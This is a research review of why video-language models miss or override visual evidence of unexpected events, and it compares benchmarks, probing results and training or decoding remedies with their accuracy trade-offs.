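All of these tests give the model at least a rough idea of what to look for. PriorPair's question names the foot and the ball, and TheaterBench lists the impossible event among the options. Even an open question about whether a video looks real suggests that it might not. According to *FADE* (2026), the ability to detect, locate and explain an anomaly without such guidance is largely unexplored.

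While building their benchmark, Liu and colleagues had a video-language model annotate ten generated clips directly, and it reported an anomaly in only one. They then had a model caption each frame separately and a language model combine the captions into a summary. This method found the anomaly in nine of the ten clips, but it also reported some anomalies that weren't there. Ten clips are only a pilot, and a method that over-reports anomalies was bound to find more. But if the difference holds up in a larger test, models can pick up much of the evidence they otherwise fail to report by describing the frames one at a time.

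## Do models miss the evidence, or see it and override it?

In a pilot by Liu and colleagues, frame-by-frame captions caught anomalies that direct annotation missed. This suggests that the frames can contain evidence that is missing from the model's ordinary answer. It is harder to establish where that evidence gets lost.

A model that reports a collision when the ball rolled past the dominoes may have missed the gap between the ball and the dominoes. Perhaps no sampled frame showed the gap, or the visual encoder's output didn't distinguish a gap from a touch. Or the output may have represented the gap, but the language model overrode that evidence because balls usually hit dominoes.

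If the model missed the visual evidence, more frames or a sharper picture should help, but rewording the question should not. If the model saw the evidence and overrode it, a narrower question might get the model to report it, and researchers should be able to find it in the model's internal activations. Overriding also predicts errors that lean towards the usual outcome, but these errors are weaker evidence of overriding than they seem, because a model that missed the visual evidence and had to guess would also guess the usual outcome. The two faults can also combine, since unclear evidence is easier to override.

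### What falls between the frames

Suppose a model receives eight evenly spaced frames from a ten-second clip. The frames are 10/8, or 1.25, seconds apart. If an event lasts half a second and starts at a random time, the chance that a frame lands inside it is 0.5/1.25, or 40%, so the model gets no frame of it 60% of the time. For n frames, a clip of T seconds and an event of d seconds that is shorter than the spacing,

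Chance of missing the event = 1 − (n × d) / T

With 16 frames the chance falls to 20%, and with 20 it reaches zero. The formula ignores small effects at the ends of the clip. One frame may still be too few, because a picture of a foot beside a ball doesn't show whether they touched a moment earlier.

Frame sampling is a poor explanation for many of the benchmark failures, though. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, most models got a frame about every quarter of a second, so a half-second event would appear in two frames. A gap visible for only a tenth of a second would still fall between frames about 60% of the time. That might account for some near misses, but not for a cup that stays intact until the clip ends. In TheaterBench, the impossible part takes up the middle 40% of the video, so even a sample of eight frames would include about three from that part.

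More frames don't reliably help either: in the tests by Chen and colleagues, they made Qwen3-VL worse at rejecting absent actions.

### Supplying the evidence in words

Another way to test for missed evidence is to give the model a written description of it. *Black Swan* did this for the Detective questions, which hide the middle of the clip, by adding human-written captions of the two visible parts to the prompt alongside the video. On 150 multiple-choice questions, the captions raised LLaVA-Video's accuracy from 58.6% to 65.0%. Adding a human-written comparison of the two parts raised it to 68.6%.

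In one of these clips, a boat comes in to dock. LLaVA-Video first chose an answer in which the boat drifts back and slams into the dock again. With captions mentioning that the boat had approached too fast and was later going in reverse, the model correctly chose the answer in which the boat bounces off the dock. Captions weren't enough for a clip of a man moving boxes of wine. The model got that one right only after a person pointed out, in a comparison, that the shelf had tipped and its contents were on the floor.

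LLaVA-Video had evidently failed to use some of what was visible. But the total gain was about 15 questions, and nearly a third of the answers were still wrong. The surprising event stayed hidden throughout, so this experiment measures how well the model understood the scenes around an accident and can't show whether it would have recognised the accident.

When Tong and colleagues replaced the whole TheaterBench video with text, InternVL3.5's perception score rose from 28.8 to 99.2 and LLaVA-Video's from 72.6 to 98.5. Both models also scored about 99 on the common-sense questions, so they could follow the instruction to ignore the strange event when the event was described in text.

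A caption supplies some of the reasoning as well as the visual details, so this result doesn't show that the models reason well and see badly. In one video, a nervous man at a podium takes hold of a microphone, which grows scales and screams at him. The frames also show his suit, his notes and the lighting, and nothing marks the microphone as the important part. Someone who writes "the microphone turns into a monster" has already decided what matters, worked out how it changed from frame to frame, and removed any doubt about whether the change was real.

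Tong and colleagues partly guarded against this by having a language model expand the beginning and the end to about 800–1,000 words each and keep the middle, which described the event, to 30–50 words. The event therefore made up only about 2% of the text. But the text and the correct option both came from the video's script, so the sentence about the event paraphrased the right answer, and a model could succeed by matching the two.

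The result rules out the possibility that InternVL3.5 rejects all impossible events, but it is consistent with both explanations. The model may have missed the event in the video and got it from the text. It may instead have detected the event but overridden it because a few ambiguous frames were not enough to outweigh its expectation. In that case, a plain statement may have been strong enough to do so.

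### One frame and a narrower question

Zhao and colleagues used visual evidence in a small pilot with VideoLLaMA3. The model described a collision that never happened in the domino video, but when they asked about the spatial relation in a single frame, it correctly identified the gap. This favours the explanation that the model overrides evidence it can see.

This result comes from a still image of one scene, and two things changed at once. The model saw one frame instead of a whole video, and the question was specifically about the space between the ball and the dominoes. Someone also had to pick a frame that showed the gap clearly. Asking the same narrow question about the full video would show which change mattered.

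In a second pilot, training VideoLLaMA3 on physics questions and answers made its errors worse. The model used correct physical concepts to give a more elaborate account of the nonexistent collision. Its errors evidently didn't come from a lack of physics knowledge, but a model that had missed the gap could give the same kind of account.

InternVL2.5's responses to the unexpected clips in PriorPair allow a larger comparison. Zhao and colleagues scored the model's report of what it observed separately from its final answer. The counts below were calculated from their percentages.

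| Type of clip | Clips | Correct observation | Correct observation, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible event | 127 | 9 | 6 |
| Possible but unexpected event | 41 | 15 | 1 |

The model gave 146 wrong verdicts, and in 139 of them its description of the evidence was already wrong. In the other seven, it described the decisive evidence correctly but gave a verdict that contradicted it. These are the clearest examples of overriding, and in six of them the model explained away an impossible event as plausible.

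Zhao and colleagues attribute the wrong descriptions of possible but unexpected events to prior expectations. They may be right, but a model that never detected the event would also describe it wrongly. The language model writes the observation, so any overriding could have happened before the first word.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can use a linear probe to study what happens inside a model before it answers. The probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal numbers while the model stays fixed. If a probe can tell forward videos from reversed ones at some stage, that stage contains information about playback direction.

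*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman T V, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) probed the open Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL family for information about whether a video ran forwards or backwards, and whether the camera was zooming in or out or panning left or right.

| Stage | Forwards or backwards | Camera movement |
|---|---|---|
| Visual encoder | 73.1% | 39.3% |
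| Projector | 71.3% | not given |
| Language model, layer 3 | 66.2% | 32–37% |
| Language model, layer 9 | 67.9% | 32–37% |
| Language model, layer 18 | 51.4% | 32–37% |
| Language model, layer 26 | 53.0% | 32–37% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% |

Models seem to miss camera movement because the encoder barely represents it, and later layers can't recover what the encoder leaves out. The probe can detect the direction of time in the encoder, but the signal disappears between layers 9 and 18 of the language model. Sethuraman T V and colleagues conclude that expectations about the natural order of events override the visual evidence in those layers.

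The models' answers fit this account. Shown a reversed clip of water being poured, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, reported nothing unusual. In a wider test of artificial anomalies, Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 91.3% of spatial ones, such as a bus pasted into a living room or a sudden colour shift, but only 30.6% of temporal ones, such as shuffled frames. Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised Qwen2.5-VL's spatial score from 19.3% to 56.2% and left its temporal score at about 3%. People scored above 90% on both. (Some of the temporal anomalies were cuts, which are common in ordinary video, so a model might have reason not to mention them.)

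The probe results suggest that the model overrides the evidence, but they don't prove it. A linear probe detects only information in a simple form, so later layers could have kept the direction of time in a form it can't detect. Those layers also prepare the next word of the answer, and they may drop the direction of time because the question doesn't seem to require it, rather than because it conflicts with what is usual in the training data. The probe's accuracy of 73.1% also isn't very high when guessing gives 50%, so some of the evidence was weak from the start. A better test would strengthen the signal in the middle layers and check whether the model then described the video as reversed.

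Evidence can also get lost between frames. Sethuraman T V and colleagues replaced each frame with four copies, each showing a different quarter of the picture, so that a viewer had to combine them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 74% to 8%. The structure of Qwen2.5-VL's encoder makes this task difficult, because it processes small windows of the picture separately and barely compares neighbouring frames. Its language model connects frames, but only after the encoder has summarised them. This matters for near misses, where a model may have to follow a ball's position over time. Still, a model that samples sparsely may never have received all four quarters, so part of the drop could be the sampling problem again.

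### When the wording pulls against the video

Overriding is easier to show when the expectation comes from the prompt. In one test, Sethuraman T V and colleagues reordered the steps in cooking videos and asked which step came first, which came last and what order they followed. They also asked the same kinds of questions about blank and unrelated videos. Between 56% and 70% of the models' errors matched the recipe's original order. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would have matched it about a third of the time. On the reordered videos, people answered correctly 94.9% of the time, compared with 69.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

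Another test gave the model a false claim from a supposedly careful viewer and asked whether it agreed. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 78.9% of these claims, and Qwen3-VL-235B rejected 41.0%. Training to follow instructions seems to make this worse: Qwen2-VL-7B rejected 37.8% before that training and 29.1% after it. The trained version also paid less attention to the video in its later layers when the prompt contained a claim. (Attention here is the weight the network gives to each part of its input. The researchers caution that such patterns are correlational.)

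To measure how much the video influenced the answer, they compared the model's probabilities for its first word when it received a real video, P, and a blank one, Q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ P(w) × log [P(w) / Q(w)]

The sum runs over every possible word w, and the result is zero if the video makes no difference. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the result was 4.27 with a neutral question and 0.48 with a leading one. When random noise replaced the blank video, the figures were 1.98 and 0.10. Sethuraman T V and colleagues take this as evidence that, with a leading prompt, the video has almost no effect on the model's output.

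Some of the drop may come from the answer format. The neutral prompt was an open question, which an answer could begin in many ways, while a published example of the leading prompt lists options labelled a to d. If the model can only begin with one of a few letters, its first word has less room to change, regardless of how it processes the video. The effect also didn't grow steadily with the strength of the prompt, since the divergence was higher for a strong suggestion (2.24) than for a weak one (2.06). Measuring both kinds of prompt in the same answer format would show how much of the drop comes from the format.

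Even if all of it is, a false claim from a user differs from a learned expectation. The domino question makes no claim about a collision for the model to agree with. These tests show that text can displace visual evidence, which makes it more plausible that a model's own expectations do so too.

### Measuring surprise without asking for an answer

A video model's prediction errors can show whether it registered an impossible event, even if the model doesn't answer in words. In *Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) compared V-JEPA's prediction errors on possible and impossible clips. V-JEPA distinguished the two well above chance, while multimodal language models, which reason through text, and models that predict raw pixels performed closer to chance.

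So a network can learn a good deal about how objects behave from video alone. That doesn't mean the language models had the same information and overrode it, because their encoders and training are different, and it is easier to do well on prediction error than to give a correct answer.

A comparison within one model avoids the first of these problems. In *SPIKE-RL*, changes in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's predictions located accidents far more often than its direct answers did. This is some of the better evidence that the information can be present in a model when its answer is wrong, although a model can respond to something unexpected without recognising what happened.

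### Does reasoning step by step help?

If models override evidence because they answer too quickly, having them reason first should help. *Black Swan* and Tong et al. both tried this, with mixed results.

| Model | Test | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Detective (event hidden) | 71.8% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o | Reporter (event visible) | 75.4% | 71.8% |
| InternVL3.5 | TheaterBench, perception | 28.8% | 13.1% |
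| InternVL3.5 | TheaterBench, common sense | 61.3% | 70.4% |
| LLaVA-Video | TheaterBench, perception | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| LLaVA-Video | TheaterBench, common sense | 27.7% | 36.7% |

Reasoning helped when the model had to infer something from general knowledge and hurt when the answer was on the screen. For GPT-4o, the differences were only about eight and five questions out of 150, so they could easily be chance. The TheaterBench results are much more reliable because they come from 984 videos. InternVL3.5 lost more than half of its correct perception answers.

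Tong and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning distracts models from the video and makes them rely more on common sense. This is plausible because each sentence of reasoning becomes part of the text that the next one depends on, so an early assumption can shape everything after it. GPT-4o did something like this with a clip of a garbage truck lifting a tree. It mentioned the tree in its reasoning, then took some green bins as a sign of routine collection and concluded that the truck would park and collect the rubbish. The truck instead malfunctioned and dropped the tree.

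Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the order of reasoning matters, using a prompt that required the model to describe what it observed before explaining it and giving a verdict. They ran the test on the computer-made scenes of IntPhys 2. Without further training, InternVL2.5 recognised more of the impossible scenes (12.7%, up from 6.9%) but fewer of the possible ones (85.6%, down from 93.5%), and its overall accuracy fell from 50.2% to 49.1%. VideoLLaMA3's overall accuracy rose from 49.0% to 49.8%. The prompt made InternVL2.5 slightly more likely to call a scene impossible, but neither model became noticeably better at distinguishing impossible scenes from possible ones.

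## What reduces these failures, and at what cost?

A remedy can seem to work simply because it makes a model flag more videos of every kind as unusual. The model then catches more of the unusual ones, even if it is no better at distinguishing them from ordinary ones. A good remedy should therefore barely reduce accuracy on ordinary videos and also help on tests that its designers didn't build.

### Mixing still frames into training videos

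Li and colleagues, who built the SCUBA and SCUFO tests, also developed a training method called StillMix. It weakens cues such as the grass in soccer clips by adding the grass to clips of other actions.

They begin by training a two-dimensional reference network, which processes height and width but not time, to predict each training video's label from single frames taken at random. Because a single frame shows no movement, the network can only learn static cues. They then run it on the training frames and put those it labels most confidently into a bank. For example, the bank would include a green pitch that the network labels "soccer" with 98% confidence, but probably not a blurred close-up of a hand.

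Then they train the actual classifier. For a random share of the training videos, they draw a frame z from the bank, repeat it for the length of the video x, and blend the two:

Mixed video = λ × x + (1 − λ) × repeated z

The number λ is drawn at random between 0 and 1. If it is 0.6 and x shows swimming, every pixel is 60% swimming clip and 40% soccer pitch. The label stays "swimming" because the frozen pitch adds no movement. Over many such mixtures, the pitch appears with many different labels, so grass becomes a poor predictor of soccer.

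The table gives results on Kinetics. FAME is an older method that cuts out the moving foreground and pastes it onto another background during training.

| Classifier | Ordinary videos | SCUBA (higher is better) | SCUFO (lower is better) | Real clips in rare scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSM | 71.1% | 37.4% | 17.2% | 57.9% |
| TSM with StillMix | 71.3% | 40.5% | 5.2% | 59.7% |
| Swin-T | 74.0% | 41.7% | 18.2% | 60.2% |
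| Swin-T with FAME | 73.8% | 48.8% | 21.3% | 60.4% |
| Swin-T with StillMix | 73.9% | 44.1% | 5.5% | 62.5% |

The large improvement on SCUFO follows partly from StillMix's design, because SCUFO videos consist of one repeated frame and StillMix trains the classifier to disregard repeated frames. The gain of about two points on real clips in rare scenes is smaller but more convincing. Some of it could be luck, since Li and colleagues trained each Kinetics model only once, but it appeared in both networks. StillMix also helped when they trained TSM on one small dataset and then fitted only a new final layer on another. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 65.7% in one case and from 45.0% to 48.0% with the datasets swapped.

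These gains come with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but training takes about 8% longer because of the reference network. A developer could probably skip that network and use random frames instead. With TSM on HMDB51, contrasted accuracy was 33.1% using the frames the network selected and 31.2% using random ones. On UCF101 the difference was 0.1 points.

### Separating static from dynamic information

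Kobayashi and colleagues object that methods like StillMix change how training videos look, so they differ from the videos the model is later used on. Their own 2025 method leaves the classifier's videos unchanged and trains a second, "static" network beside it. Both networks learn to predict the action. In one version, the static network receives the same video with its frames shuffled, or a single frame repeated throughout, so it can't use the order of events.

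During training, a measure called the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) estimates how strongly the two networks' features depend on each other. The classifier has to reduce this dependence, which should remove information that is available without the order of frames. A further penalty applies if the setting can be predicted from the classifier's features. In effect, the classifier minimises

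Action error − β × scene-prediction error + λ × HSIC

where β and λ set the strength of the two penalties. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in StillMix.)

The table shows TimeSformer's results on the 32 order-dependent Kinetics actions.

| Version | Ordinary videos | Background-Only Ratio | Swap Human Accuracy | Swap Background Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.9% | 77.0% | 9.6% | 36.3% |
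| HSIC penalty only | 74.5% | 70.4% | 16.1% | 30.7% |
| Both penalties from the start | 69.5% | 71.0% | 15.0% | 27.5% |
| Scene penalty added halfway | 73.9% | 66.5% | 14.6% | 29.4% |

(Swap Background Error is a share of wrong predictions here.)

The method reduced reliance on the background but lowered accuracy on ordinary videos by 6 to 11 points, and even the best version kept two-thirds of its accuracy when the people were erased. On UCF101, adding the scene penalty halfway lowered Swap Background Error from 32.7% to 27.5%, while accuracy on ordinary videos barely changed, from 91.8% to 91.6%. But the HSIC penalty alone lowered the error further, to 25.7%, so the scene penalty doesn't always help.

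The two methods can't be ranked directly because the researchers used different networks and tests, but the evidence for StillMix is better so far. StillMix hardly changed ordinary accuracy, which suggests that the gap Kobayashi and colleagues worry about does little harm. It also improved results on real footage, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues measured bias on composite videos.

Another option is to keep the background but give the classifier a separate view of the person. Zhou and colleagues fed the whole video into one branch of a network and the cut-out person into another. On their 50 actions, adding the two branches' features raised ordinary accuracy from 49.9% to 52.2% and lowered Swap Background Error from 23.4% to 20.4%.

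Training the original one-branch classifier on people pasted onto unrelated photographs, as well as on ordinary videos, produced a bigger reduction in Swap Background Error, to 14.4%, but lowered ordinary accuracy to 46.6%. Part of the gain may come from how closely the pasted training videos resemble the swap test. But accuracy also rose on Mimetics, which consists of real clips with nothing pasted in, from 6.9% to 10.2%.

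### Keeping space and time apart in a language model

Bae and colleagues built MASH-VLM to stop a video-language model from inferring a boxing ring when it sees boxing, or skiers when it sees snow. MASH-VLM divides visual information into spatial and temporal tokens. Spatial tokens average the frames over time, so they mostly represent what is in the scene and where. Temporal tokens summarise each whole frame and the differences between neighbouring frames, so they mostly represent change.

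In an ordinary language model, attention lets these tokens draw on each other, so the two kinds soon mix. MASH-VLM adds a number M(i, j) to the attention score between visual tokens i and j:

M(i, j) = 0 if both are spatial or both are temporal
M(i, j) = −∞ if one is spatial and the other temporal

The model converts scores into weights with an exponential function, so a score of −∞ becomes a weight of zero. A snowy slope encoded in the spatial tokens therefore can't directly alter the temporal tokens. The text tokens can still use both spatial and temporal tokens.

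The other change is to how tokens are numbered. Language models number their tokens in order, and a text token may give too much weight to the nearest visual tokens. If three temporal tokens are followed by six spatial tokens and then the question, ordinary numbering puts the temporal tokens at positions 1–3, the spatial tokens at 4–9 and the first word of the question at 10. The last temporal token is seven places from that word, and the last spatial token is next to it. MASH-VLM adds a second numbering that puts the temporal tokens at 4–6, the spatial tokens at 1–6 and the first word at 7, so the last token of each kind is next to the question. Half of the number pairs that represent each token use the old positions and half use the new ones.

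On UNSCENE, MASH-VLM correctly answered 54.9% of the pairs about actions in empty scenes and 80.3% of those about where unusual actions took place. The best earlier models scored 33.6% and 51.0%. But on actions in unusual places, MASH-VLM scored 38.4%, below VideoChat2 at 42.0% and ST-LLM at 44.4%, and its written descriptions of those actions were no better than ST-LLM's. So MASH-VLM would be less likely to invent the boxing ring, but there's no sign that it is better at recognising boxing in a library.

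Bae and colleagues also tested the design with parts removed. Blocking attention between the two kinds of token raised the UNSCENE average from 42.1% to 45.4%, and the extra positions, which account for most of the gain, raised it to 57.9%. These averages cover all three kinds of question, so they don't show which kind improved. On MVBench, a general video test, the complete design scored 57.6%, about two points more than the model without either change. The design doesn't seem to reduce general ability, but it requires rebuilding and retraining the model.

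### Training on matched pairs

Zhao and colleagues left the model's design alone and changed what it learns from. Their method, PhyAR (Physics-Anchored Reasoner), uses the 660 training pairs in PriorPair. For each video, the model learns to write an observation, an attribution and a verdict, in that order. For a mug that casts no shadow on a brightly lit wall, the observation describes the missing shadow. The attribution explains that an opaque mug should block the light, and the verdict is that the video is physically invalid. Training raises the probability of each word of this answer, given the video, the question and the words before it:

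Loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(word t | video, question, earlier words)

Here n is the length of the answer. Each update to the model's parameters uses both videos in a pair, so the model can't lower its error on both just by making the usual verdict more likely. Zhao and colleagues kept the visual encoder fixed and trained the projector and the language model through small added matrices, with about 38 million parameters for an 8-billion-parameter model. Training InternVL2.5 took about three hours on four graphics cards.

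InternVL2.5's pair accuracy rose from 13.10% to 45.83%, or from 22 to 77 of the 168 test pairs, and VideoLLaMA3's rose from 23 pairs to 70. InternVL2.5 improved from 4 to 10 of the 22 near misses and from 11 to 15 of the 19 pairs in which contact lacks its usual result. Accuracy on ordinary clips fell from 98.8% to 92.3% for InternVL2.5 and from 97.6% to 84.5% for VideoLLaMA3. On Video-MME, a general multiple-choice test, both models stayed within about half a point of their earlier scores.

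Since the encoder didn't change, the information that produced these gains was already in its output. That supports the view that models fail to use evidence they have. But the information may have been signs that the video was edited or generated, rather than evidence of the event itself.

After training, InternVL2.5 gave the right verdict on 56 of the 127 impossible clips, but by Zhao and colleagues' percentages it correctly described the decisive evidence in only 34 of those 56. On the possible but unexpected clips, such as near misses, 27 of its 29 correct verdicts came with a correct description. The improvement on these clips therefore looks more like better observation than the improvement on the impossible clips does.

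### Which part of PhyAR does the work?

Zhao and colleagues retrained InternVL2.5 with parts of the method missing.

| Training | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 13.10% |
| Verdicts only, videos shuffled separately | 29.17% |
| Verdicts only, matched pairs together | 34.52% |
| Full answers, videos shuffled separately | 36.31% |
| Full answers, random pairs from the same category | 42.86% |
| Full answers, matched pairs together | 45.83% |

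About half of the total gain came from plain training on the same videos to predict only the verdict. Exact matching improved on random pairing by only five test pairs, which could be chance.

Training only on impossible events lowered accuracy on possible-but-unexpected pairs from 36.6% to 29.3%, and training only on possible events lowered accuracy on impossible pairs from 5.5% to 1.6%. If the model had learned a general habit of trusting the video, each kind of training should have helped with both. Combining the two kinds did help, as adding the possible events to the training set raised accuracy on impossible pairs from 26.0% to 40.9%.

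The test pairs come from the same production process as the training pairs, so IntPhys 2 is a stricter test.

| Model | Possible scenes | Impossible scenes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 | 93.5% | 6.9% | 50.2% |
| InternVL2.5 with PhyAR | 45.5% | 56.7% | 51.1% |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 80.2% | 17.8% | 49.0% |
| VideoLLaMA3 with PhyAR | 54.7% | 49.8% | 52.3% |

With 1,012 scenes, the margin of error is about three points, so neither trained model is clearly better than guessing. Assuming all its answers were readable, the trained InternVL2.5 called 56.7% of the impossible scenes impossible, but it also called 54.5% of the possible scenes impossible. Zhao and colleagues are right that the reduction in bias generalises, but the ability to tell possible scenes from impossible ones does not.

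One possible reason is that every scene in IntPhys 2 is computer-generated, so a model can't use signs of generation to tell possible scenes from impossible ones, though it sometimes can in PriorPair. Another is that IntPhys 2 looks too different from the training videos.

### Following objects through the frames

Motamed and colleagues suspected that video-language models lose track of movement because they encode each frame separately. Their method, TRAVL, uses a tracking program to follow points through a video. It adds an attention layer in which a patch of one frame can exchange information only with patches on the same track in other frames. If a ball vanishes and reappears elsewhere, its track breaks, which should make the jump easier to detect. A second new layer connects the patches within each frame. Training updates only these layers and the projector.

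The table shows results for LLaVA-NeXT on ImplausiBench. For the description columns, people judged whether the model described the video correctly. For the label columns, the model only had to classify the video as plausible or implausible.

| Version | Real, description | Implausible, description | Real, label | Implausible, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 3.3% | 98.7% | 10.0% |
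| Fine-tuned without TRAVL's layers | 45.3% | 34.0% | 45.3% | 83.3% |
| Fine-tuned with TRAVL | 47.3% | 52.7% | 57.3% | 84.0% |

TRAVL is much less accurate on real videos than the original model. Motamed and colleagues call the original's 98.7% accuracy on them misleading, because it called almost everything plausible, and they prefer to compare TRAVL with the plain fine-tuned version. That is the right comparison for judging the tracking layers, but someone deciding whether to use TRAVL would still care that it calls 43% of real videos implausible, a much worse record on ordinary footage than PhyAR's.

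The training set has 1,961 real videos and 1,521 generated ones. A serious concern is that every generated video in it is implausible, as in ImplausiBench, so the model may have learned to label videos implausible when they show signs of being generated.

The descriptions are better evidence, because detecting that footage is generated wouldn't show a model what was wrong in the scene. The fine-tuned model flagged nearly the same share of implausible videos with and without the tracking layers, but with them it correctly described 28 more of the 150, so TRAVL probably did improve its ability to follow events.

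### Subtracting the expected answer

Contrastive decoding requires no training. In the visual version, which Leng and colleagues introduced in 2024 for still images, the model processes the question twice, once with the real picture and once with a copy blurred by noise. The blurred copy shows roughly what the model would answer from expectation alone. For each candidate word y, the method combines the two scores:

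New score(y) = (1 + α) × score(y with the real video) − α × score(y with the blurred video)

The number α sets how much of the expected answer to subtract. Suppose that the candidates are "toppled" and "missed" and that α is 1. (The scores are invented.)

| Candidate | Real video | Blurred video | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Toppled" | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2 × 2.0 − 3.0 = 1.0 |
| "Missed" | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 × 1.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 |

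With ordinary decoding, the model gives "toppled" a probability of 73%. After the subtraction, "missed" wins with 62%.

If the blurred video gives only the base rate, the method raises the strength of the visual evidence, expressed as odds, to the power 1 + α. Setting α to 1 therefore corrects a model that underweights evidence by taking its square root. With the earlier odds of 99 to 1 for toppling and evidence of 500 to 1 for a miss, this restores the proper 17% for "toppled". But the same setting makes a model that already weighs evidence correctly overweight it. If the frames favour a miss by only 20 to 1, the method squares that to 400 to 1 and makes "missed" about 80% likely, when "toppled" should still be the answer.

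Tong and colleagues applied the method to TheaterBench.

| Model | Perception | Common sense | Combined | Flexibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 28.8% | 61.3% | 32.7% | 2.6 |
| InternVL3.5 with contrastive decoding | 63.2% | 33.8% | 37.4% | 1.7 |
| LLaVA-Video | 72.6% | 27.7% | 10.8% | 1.0 |
| LLaVA-Video with contrastive decoding | 84.7% | 10.8% | 9.7% | 0.2 |

Two other decoding methods had similar effects. When the researchers reversed the subtraction to strengthen the expected answer, InternVL3.5's perception score fell to 2.3% and its common-sense score rose to 76.8%. They conclude that such methods only move a model's bias from one side to the other.

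They are right for this benchmark, since the subtraction works the same way whether the question is about the video or about what normally happens. But more than doubling InternVL3.5's perception score helps someone who only wants to know what a camera recorded. The drawback that would matter to them is false reports of strange events in ordinary videos, which the common-sense question doesn't measure. Processing everything twice also makes each answer slower or more expensive.

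### Training on surreal videos

Tong and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on counter-intuitive scenes, which raised InternVL3.5's flexibility score from 2.6 to 13.1 and LLaVA-Video's from 1.0 to 4.9. Unlike contrastive decoding, fine-tuning raised the share of videos on which the models got all three questions right, but both still scored far below Gemini 3 Flash's 55.0.

After the training, InternVL3.5 gave more attention to the surreal frames when the question was about the video, and more to the words describing the ordinary beginning and end when it was about common sense. This fits Tong and colleagues' view that the model had learned to switch between using the video and using common sense. But it could instead have learned the test's format, in which the strange option is correct for one question and the ordinary option for another. Questions in a different format, about filmed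 events such as real near misses, would help distinguish these explanations.

### How common must unusual events be?

Whether a remedy is worth using depends on how often the unexpected happens. Suppose that it loses L points of accuracy on ordinary videos and gains G points on unusual ones. If all errors are equally bad, it improves overall accuracy only when the share of unusual videos is above

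Break-even share = L / (L + G)

| Remedy | Points lost | Points gained | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| StillMix, Swin-T, real clips in rare scenes | 0.1 | 2.3 | 4% |
| Pasted backgrounds, Slow-Only, Mimetics | 3.4 | 3.4 | 50% |
| PhyAR, InternVL2.5, PriorPair | 6.5 | 37.5 | 15% |
| PhyAR, VideoLLaMA3, PriorPair | 13.1 | 36.3 | 27% |
| TRAVL, LLaVA-NeXT, labels only | 41.4 | 74.0 | 36% |

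Unusual events make up far less than 15% of most footage, so PhyAR would usually lower InternVL2.5's overall accuracy. But errors are seldom equally bad. A pool camera does much more harm by missing a drowning than by raising a false alarm. If a missed event is k times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even share becomes L / (L + kG). When k is 10, this share falls to 1.7% for PhyAR on InternVL2.5 and 5.3% for TRAVL.

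On IntPhys 2, PhyAR lowered InternVL2.5's score by 48.0 points on possible scenes and raised it by 49.8 points on impossible ones. If the test scores hold for the footage in question and all errors count equally, PhyAR reduces total errors only when more than about 49% of scenes are impossible.
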